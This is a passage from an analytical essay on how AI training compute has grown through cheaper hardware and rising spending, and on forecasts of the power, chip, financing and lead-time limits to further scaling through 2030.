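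Sutton's argument is about decades, so his premise depends on the underlying cost continuing to fall. A shortage multiplies the price by some factor. If rents rose permanently from the cost of providing the computation to four times that cost, Sutton's timetable would slip by about three and a half years, and after that computation would get cheaper at the old rate. To cancel growth of 49% a year, the shortage factor would also have to grow by 49% a year. After ten years, customers would be paying more than 50 times what the computation cost to provide, and anyone able to build a data centre would have a very strong incentive to build one.

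More expensive silicon or memory, by contrast, would raise the underlying cost of a chip, but a single increase would have little effect on the trend. Suppose silicon and memory account for $10,000 of a $40,000 chip, and TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, and the memory makers all raise their prices by 20%. If NVIDIA passes on the extra $2,000, the chip costs 5% more. Chips that improve by 49% a year make up for that in about six weeks. To end the trend, these suppliers would have to keep raising their prices every year, as fast as the chips improved.

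For someone planning a single research project, the rental price of chips matters more than the underlying cost of computation. On Ornn's index, a budget that rented 100 B200 chips in March 2026 would have rented 26 in December. A research group with a fixed budget could rent less computation each month, so it had good reason to use its knowledge of the problem to reduce the amount it needed.

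## How much of AI's computing growth came from higher spending

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as computation got cheaper. Since then it has grown much faster, mainly because developers have used more chips and run them for longer. For the largest models since 2018, faster chips accounted for about a quarter of the growth. In an estimate based on costs, cheaper computation accounts for a larger share, about two-fifths, and higher spending for the other three-fifths.

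### The break around 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gathered estimates of the training compute of 123 milestone systems. They fitted one trend to the years before 2010, one to ordinary models after 2010, and one to a group of unusually large models:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 1.5× |
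| 2010–2022, ordinary models | 72 | 6 months | 4.3× |
| 2015–2022, large models | 16 | 10 months | 2.3× |

The margin of error for the first row runs from 17 to 29 months, which includes both Moore's two years and Sutton's 18 months. Nineteen systems is a small sample, but training compute grew about 7 billion-fold over those 58 years, so a few bad estimates wouldn't change the rate much. Judging by price records for AI chips since 2023, the amount of computing a fixed budget buys is now growing at about the same rate, 1.5 times a year.

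The large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the companies behind them could break the trend because they had larger training budgets. But the researchers separated the large models from the ordinary ones partly by intuition, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", had already described the faster growth. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo. That meant doubling every 3.4 months. At Sutton's rate, it would have grown about elevenfold. OpenAI attributed some of the growth to GPUs and TPUs, but more of it to researchers who found ways to use many chips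 at once and were willing to pay for them.

The 3.4-month doubling time is probably too short for the field as a whole. It comes from 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute to play games against itself. Three years later, the language model GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much.

In a later addendum, OpenAI extended its record of the compute used in AI back to 1959 and found that it doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI also reported that the "AI winters", when funding for the field fell sharply, had little effect on how much compute researchers used. This suggests that the falling price of computation drove this growth more than budgets did.

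Training compute began growing faster seven to nine years before Sutton wrote his essay, and OpenAI published an explanation for the change ten months before the essay. From 2012 to 2019, training compute doubled every six months and grew by a factor of about 16,000, compared with a factor of 25 if it had doubled every 18 months. Sutton's explanation, that computation kept getting cheaper, fits the first half-century of AI well, but by 2019 falling prices were no longer the main reason that general methods were getting more computation.

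### Chips, speed and time

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Training AlexNet took two gaming GPUs five to six days. Each GPU had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumes a utilisation of 33%. Multiplying the number of GPUs, training time, peak speed and utilisation gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations the network's design requires gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so the method works well here.

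OpenAI's notes contain enough detail to compare AlexNet with Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 experiment at Google in which a program designed and trained 12,800 networks:

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 800 | 400× | 8.6 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.58 trillion FLOP/s | 4.2 trillion FLOP/s | 2.7× | 1.4 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 28 days | 5.1× | 2.3 |
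| Training compute | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5,400× | 12.4 |

The growth factors multiply, so the last column uses their base-2 logarithms, or doublings, which can be added up to give shares of the total. Faster chips supplied 1.4 of the 12.4 doublings, or 11%, and extra chips supplied 70%. This is an extreme case, because 12,800 separate networks are easy to spread over many chips.

Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that the number of chips could rise so quickly at first because, until about 2018, researchers' experiments were small relative to the hardware that already existed, so they could scale up by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large clusters built for the purpose, and growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed to about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but it fits the field's move from two gaming GPUs to 800 data-centre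 GPUs in four years.

Epoch AI has done the same calculation for frontier models since 2018, defined as the ten with the most training compute at any time. It fitted a separate trend to each quantity:

| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 0.50 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.76 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 0.61 | 33% |
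| Product | 3.65× | 1.87 | |

Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute every two years, much as they did before 2010. That accounts for half a doubling a year, and the other 1.4 came from using more chips and running them for longer.

The product is lower than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI finds when it measures the growth of training compute directly. Each row is based on a different set of models, because developers disclose different facts about different models. Utilisation might account for a little of the gap. It rose by about 10% a year in the 22 models with usable figures, but that is too small a sample to conclude much.

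The shares are fairly stable. For the top five models alone, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, possibly because NVIDIA introduced its matrix instructions in 2017. If the other two rows stayed the same, faster chips would then account for a third of the growth.

### What the training runs cost

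These shares don't account for the price of the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for 45 frontier models released between October 2015 and December 2023.

Their preferred method calculates the cost of a training run as the value its hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out, so a new $100 million cluster would lose $8–9 million over a 100-day run. For GPT-4, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy but the final training run cost $40 million.

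The cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold. Dividing one by the other gives growth in computation per dollar of 1.75 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplied 61% of the growth and cheaper computation 39%. Other ways of measuring cost give spending a similar or larger share:

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | Spending's share of growth in compute |
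|---|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value plus energy | 2.4× | 61% |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 2.9× | 74% |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.6× | 67% |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5× | 64% |

The 95% interval for the first row is 2.0 to 3.1 times a year, which puts spending's share between 48% and 79%. The second row, which leaves out Google's TPUs, may be more reliable because Google didn't sell them and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost. They used about $5,000, based on manufacturing costs and the prices of similar GPUs. But leaving the TPUs out removes nearly half the models, and Google's computation really was cheaper.

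Electricity averaged 9% of hardware and energy costs, so chips that used no energy would have made these training runs only about a tenth cheaper. This matters for Brooks's and Welling's objections about power.

The estimates cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as that run. For the four models they studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost. The calculation above leaves out this pay because it doesn't buy computation.

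### Why the two shares differ

Faster chips account for 27% of the growth in Epoch AI's calculation, while cheaper computation accounts for 39% in the calculation based on costs. One would expect the second share to be smaller, because chips have become more expensive and computation per dollar should therefore have grown more slowly than speed per chip. In Cottier and colleagues' price data, NVIDIA's P100 cost about $5,700 in 2016 and its A100 cost $15,000 in 2020.

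More than half the difference comes from the gap between 3.65-fold and 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute. At the lower rate, the share of growth that came from cheaper computation falls from 39% to 32%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how long chips stay in use. The cost calculation treats old chips as cheaper because they have already lost much of their value. By the time Google trained Gemini Ultra, for example, its TPUs were two years old and had lost more than half their value. A developer that keeps its chips longer therefore pays less for each operation, even though the chips are no faster.

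The assumed rate at which hardware loses value is also uncertain. It matches the rate at which GPUs improved at 32-bit arithmetic, and Cottier and colleagues note that it would be faster if it included gains from using shorter numbers. New hardware would then lose more value during a training run, but older hardware would be worth less at the start. This could change the estimated cost of a single run a lot but affect the trend less.

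The two studies also cover different years and models, and the growth rate of compute is sensitive to a few outliers. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because they distort the trend. With them included, frontier compute grew only 3.3-fold a year after 2018, and a 2.4-fold annual rise in cost would account for 73% of that growth.

The two studies give closer estimates of how much chip time developers bought. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year and training time grew 1.53-fold, so total chip time grew about 2.6-fold a year. Training costs at cloud rental prices grew at the same rate. An hour on a typical frontier chip therefore seems to have cost about the same from year to year, even as the chips got faster. Developers got most of the gain in speed as cheaper computation and spent most of the extra money on more chip hours.

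### Ten years on a fixed budget

A share of 39% makes cheaper computation sound almost as important as spending, but the effects multiply over time. The table compares two imaginary labs that start with the same amount of compute. The first never raises its budget, and the second raises it as fast as the developers of frontier models did:

| After ten years | Computation per dollar | Spending | Training compute |
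|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 1.41× a year | 31× | 1× | 31× |
| Fixed budget, 1.75× a year | 270× | 1× | 270× |
| Frontier budget, 1.75× a year | 270× | 6,300× | 1.7 million× |

The first row assumes that computation per dollar grows only as fast as speed per chip, and the second uses the rate implied by training costs. If the second lab began with a budget of $1 million, it would end up spending $6.3 billion on a single run. Without spending more, the first lab would need about 26 years at the faster rate, or 42 at the slower one, to reach 1.7 million times its original compute. By this measure, larger budgets brought the growth forward by 16 to 32 years.

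Even a fixed budget buys about 31 times as much computation after ten years. At the historical rate, that would add about 360 Elo points to a chess program, so a general method could still overtake a rival that had stopped improving. But a researcher in 2018 who expected budgets to stay flat would have badly misjudged how soon this would happen.

Companies may have spent more partly because computation got cheaper, so this kind of comparison can understate how much the growth depended on Sutton's premise. The second lab can buy 1.7 million times its original compute for $6.3 billion, but without better chips the same compute would cost $1.7 trillion. Nobody would pay that, and a lab that expected such a bill might never have begun to scale up.

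### Spending in 2025 and 2026

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also finds that capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year between early 2023 and early 2026.

These figures fit the price records for AI chips. Spending growth of 1.7 times a year and price-performance growth of 1.49 times multiply to 2.5. Spending accounts for 58% of that growth, close to the 61% for training runs. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and other companies also buy chips. But it suggests that spending has accounted for about three-fifths of computing growth across the industry, not only in the largest training runs.

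OpenAI and Anthropic have relied even more on higher spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates both companies' computing capacity in H100-chip equivalents. OpenAI's grew from about 100,000 at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. The power capacity of its data centres tripled each year over the same period, so most of the growth came from adding data centre capacity rather than from getting more computation out of each megawatt.

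OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. If a threefold rise in spending buys another fourfold rise in computing capacity, higher spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These sums pay for serving customers as well as for training.

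Some of the extra money in 2026 went to higher rents for computing. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. If a lab triples its spending while its rents rise by 30%, its rented computation grows only 2.3-fold. Labs that signed long contracts before the shortage would have avoided most of the increase in rents.

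The two labs could also grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Together they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab with a small share can rent chips that would otherwise have gone to other customers, so its compute can quadruple in a year when the world's total triples.

The large cloud companies, which own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, have begun to spend more than their businesses bring in. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) adds up the accounts of the same five companies. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres. Their operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs, was $542.9 billion. Capital spending had never exceeded operating cash flow in records going back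 to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left after capital spending.

In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, because cash flow was growing by only 23% a year. Capital spending could grow three times as fast for several years because it started well below cash flow. Spending then accelerated, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year before.

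Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter, while Alphabet fell $9.1 billion short and raised about $41 billion by selling shares and borrowing, according to Ehsan. Meta also spent more than its operations brought in, though it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI looked in June, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years it stays in use. But as a group they can no longer pay for further growth with the cash from their operations, so the part of AI's computing growth that comes from higher spending now depends partly on savings and investors.

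### Whether leading models outgrow better hardware

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) write in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that a common reply to worries about the cost of AI is that Moore's law will keep computation affordable, and they cite Sutton's essay as an example. They answer that the compute needs of leading models grow faster than hardware improves.

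They are right about the growth rates. Frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, while computation per dollar grew at most 1.75-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, would take 567 times as much compute. If computation per dollar grows by 49% a year, a team with a fixed budget would have to wait 16 years to afford that increase. If the team's compute grew as fast as that of frontier models, the same increase would take less than four and a half years.

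Their evidence on memory is less convincing. They say that large models double in size every five months, while the cost of a gigabyte of memory has hardly changed in a decade. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory's share of the cost of AI chips' components has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. But the price of an accelerator already includes its memory, and accelerators still gave more performance per dollar each year.

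The word "needs" is also misleading, because companies chose to train models with 4.2 times as much compute each year. They did so because larger models worked better and competitors were building them. Varoquaux and colleagues themselves argue that small models work well for many tasks, such as finding organs in medical images. The cost of the largest training run is irrelevant to those tasks.

They also argue that greater efficiency can increase the total use of computation, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. AlexNet's switch to GPUs could have made AI research cheap, but developers then used far more GPUs. If this is right, falling prices helped cause the higher spending, and their shares of the growth in computing can't be fully separated.

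These figures are consistent with Sutton's premise that computation gets cheaper, but not with the conclusion others draw from it, that researchers only have to wait. A university group with a fixed budget can afford about 50% more computation each year, but the cost of a frontier training run more than doubles, so the group falls further behind.

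## Forecasts of how long computing growth can last

Spending on AI cannot grow several-fold a year forever, because it would soon exceed the value of everything the world produces. In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year, and forecasters have since tried to work out when the growth must slow. The early forecasts differed mainly in their assumptions about how much anyone would pay.

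### The early forecasts

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of a unit of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Under these assumptions, companies would fall behind the trend between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the government by mid-2024. Much cheaper specialized chips might add three or four years.

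Carey meant these as the latest possible dates, and the trend ended long before then. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5–12 million, about as much as AlphaGo Zero. A run that kept up with the trend would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion.

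Carey's hardware assumption has held up well. It implies that computation per dollar grows by 21% to 78% a year, and the rates of 33% and 49% found in price records fall within that range. But developers stopped raising their budgets at roughly a two-thousandth of Carey's limit for companies. OpenAI overestimated by even more. It thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentives were strong enough, and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

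In another 2018 post, *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's figures were bad news for anyone hoping for fast progress. If compute had grown faster than people realized, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He gave no budget or date of his own, but he expected progress to slow "pretty soon" and the results by then to be underwhelming. He was right that growth in compute would slow, but too pessimistic about what the compute would achieve. GPT-3, with at most about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute, could write news articles that people mistook for human work.

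Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, derived a minimum for how fast the need for compute grows:

1. The error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data.
2. Neural networks work best with more parameters (the numbers they learn) than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too.
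3. Training compute is proportional to data times parameters, so it grows sixteenfold.

The compute required therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance. In published results on ImageNet, they found that it grew as roughly the ninth power, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The best system had an error rate of 11.5%. They estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time.

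That estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes 28 times as much compute if the exponent is 4 and 1,800 times as much if it is 9. The factor of 100,000 implies an exponent of about 14, which is the result of estimating compute from the chips and training time instead. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10¹⁹.

Thompson and colleagues agreed with the first step of Sutton's argument. In their simulation, only 10 of 1,000 variables mattered. A model that used variables chosen by an expert, who had correctly picked nine of the 10, learned fast and then levelled off, while a model that considered all 1,000 needed far more data and computation but eventually did better. They doubted only that people could keep paying for the second approach, and suggested that the field might have to turn to more efficient methods, including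 some that use expert knowledge.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" gave no date, but expected computing limits to constrain many applications "soon". It estimated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, and Grok 4's training run has since used a twentieth of that. The paper underestimated how much developers would pay for computing. Nobody would spend $100 billion on recognizing images slightly better, but a language model can do thousands of tasks after one training run, so its developer can justify spending much more than the developer of an image classifier could.

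In *AI and Compute*, a study for a Georgetown University think tank, Lohn and Musser (2022) used Google's cloud prices to estimate what the largest training run would cost if OpenAI's trend continued. The cost would reach $450 million by the end of 2021, match the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022, and exceed US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and had perhaps broken already.

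They were right about that trend, but they also concluded that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. They also underestimated how quickly hardware would improve, expecting computation per dollar to double roughly every four years, about half the speed in the later price records. And they overestimated the supply of chips, putting NVIDIA's shipments to data centres at 28 million GPUs a year, when it reportedly shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022.

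| Forecast | Spending assumption | Predicted end | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Up to $20 billion (companies) or $200 billion (US government) per experiment | 2022–2024 at the latest, without much cheaper chips | Trend broke by 2021, at about $10 million | Willingness to pay, too high |
| Garfinkel | None given | "Pretty soon" | Growth slowed, but results kept improving | Value of compute, too low |
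| Thompson and colleagues | $100 billion is prohibitive | "Soon" | Compute grew about fourfold a year | Willingness to pay, too low |
| Lohn and Musser | Over $13 billion per run is improbable | By the end of 2024 | Old trend had already broken, but fourfold growth continued | Willingness to pay, too low over the long run; hardware prices and supply |

### Limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, written in 2024, asked how large a training run would be technically possible by the end of the decade if someone were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each possible limit would allow:

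| Limit | Available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the network and between chips. Adding chips can't remove it, because each training step has to wait for the previous one to finish. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first obstacle, followed by chips.

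That target is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. Reaching it by the end of 2030 takes threefold growth a year from Grok 4's release, down from the fourfold growth needed in 2024.

**Electric power.** Epoch AI based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip used about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied US company could get about 8 gigawatts for one run, spread over several sites.

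Companies are adding power faster than that estimate required. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, that outside forecasters expect it and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI power. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts in 2027, about 4 would therefore go to training. That is less than the 2030 run would need, but OpenAI would have three more years to add the rest.

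Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. But Epoch AI projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by early 2028. If its chips ran at a third of their peak 8-bit speed for nine months, they could do about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, six times the amount that Thompson and colleagues thought prohibitive.

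**Chips and memory.** A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. Because one lab could probably get only a fifth of the supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, roughly two-thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Shipments of Google's chips are growing even faster for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

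The supply of chips will probably also limit the leading labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

### Construction and waiting times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A lab can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but expanding much further eventually requires new power stations and chip factories:

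| Step | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

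Epoch AI's five-year delay seems long for an increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is less than two tenfold steps. The delays add up because Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one expansion, wait to see whether the resulting products earn money, and only then pay for the next. The total delay could be much shorter if investors are willing to start the next project before they have results from the last.

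So far, companies have been willing to spend more. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI started from. Companies have also built quickly: xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. The pause in the growth of the largest site until late 2027 looks more like the slowdown Epoch AI predicted, although one pause is weak evidence. Construction of new chip factories is harder to speed up, and these factories matter most once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of existing chip production.

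### The longest useful training run

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that waits to start training can use better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a lab wants to release a model on a fixed date. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold, which together make about fourfold. Each month of waiting therefore makes the rest of the run about 12% more productive. In a 12-month run, losing a month costs only about 8% of the computing time, so the lab should start later. In a four-month run, it costs 25%, so the lab should start at once. The balance lies at

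longest useful run = 1 / ln(yearly improvement) = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval is 6 to 14 months, mostly because it is unsure how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same formula would give less than six months.

Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

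If training runs stop getting longer, developers could make up the difference with more chips. Using twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same at rental prices, but the lab needs all the chips, and the power for them, at the same time. Limits on power and chip supply would therefore matter more.

### Who lends the money

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a project it announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders also provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

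Lenders demanded a higher interest rate when they bore more of the risk. Most of the debt guaranteed by Broadcom pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Part of the gap is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

That seems right for projects of this size. But only 13% of the chip debt relies on Anthropic and its chips alone, and the rest depends on a supplier whose sales would also fall if AI spending fell. The lenders want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same ratio, Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before capital spending at the largest cloud companies exceeded the cash from their operations.

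The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's financing fits this figure, with about $34 billion per gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for buildings. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth will continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

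### How soon spending reaches 1% of world output

Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. Taking 1% as $1.1 trillion, the time to reach it is

years = log(limit ÷ current spending) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Frontier training costs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2015 and 2023, which is a tenfold increase every 2.6 years. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but extending that trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 gives about $1 billion for a frontier run at the end of 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, which is an upper bound on the cost of a single run.

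| Starting figure for 2026 | Years to $1.1 trillion at 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|
| One training run, extrapolated: $1 billion | 8.0 |
| OpenAI's total compute spending: $50 billion | 3.5 |
| All AI capital spending: $1 trillion | 0.1 |

A single run would therefore cost 1% of world output around 2034, while total capital spending is almost at that level now. The hardware for the run would become a problem sooner. GPT-4's hardware cost about 20 times as much as its final training run. At that ratio, a $55 billion run in mid-2031 would need $1.1 trillion of hardware. Longer runs would lower the ratio, since each would use up more of the hardware's value.

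Total AI spending can clearly pass 1% of world output, but a further tenfold increase is much less plausible. Spending would reach 10% of world output by late 2029 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, or by mid-2031 if it grew 70% a year, the recent rate for capital spending. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. If total spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add a lot of computing power every year, and new chips would still be better than old ones.

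### What slower growth would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

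In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If labs divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the model reduces to

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute

with both growth rates measured in doublings per year. Suppose compute slows from fourfold growth a year to twofold, or from two doublings to one. The time horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from 16-hour tasks to a month of work, about 167 hours, would take four years instead of two.

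For their slowdown scenario, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. Growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, agents complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% success is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

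They tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

The weakest assumption is that only compute limits research on algorithms. If human researchers or AI systems can find better algorithms without many more experiments, the delays will be shorter. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. If the assumption holds, a shortage of compute would also slow the search for better general methods, which is one problem for Sutton's thesis.

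### Energy limits and the value of long forecasts

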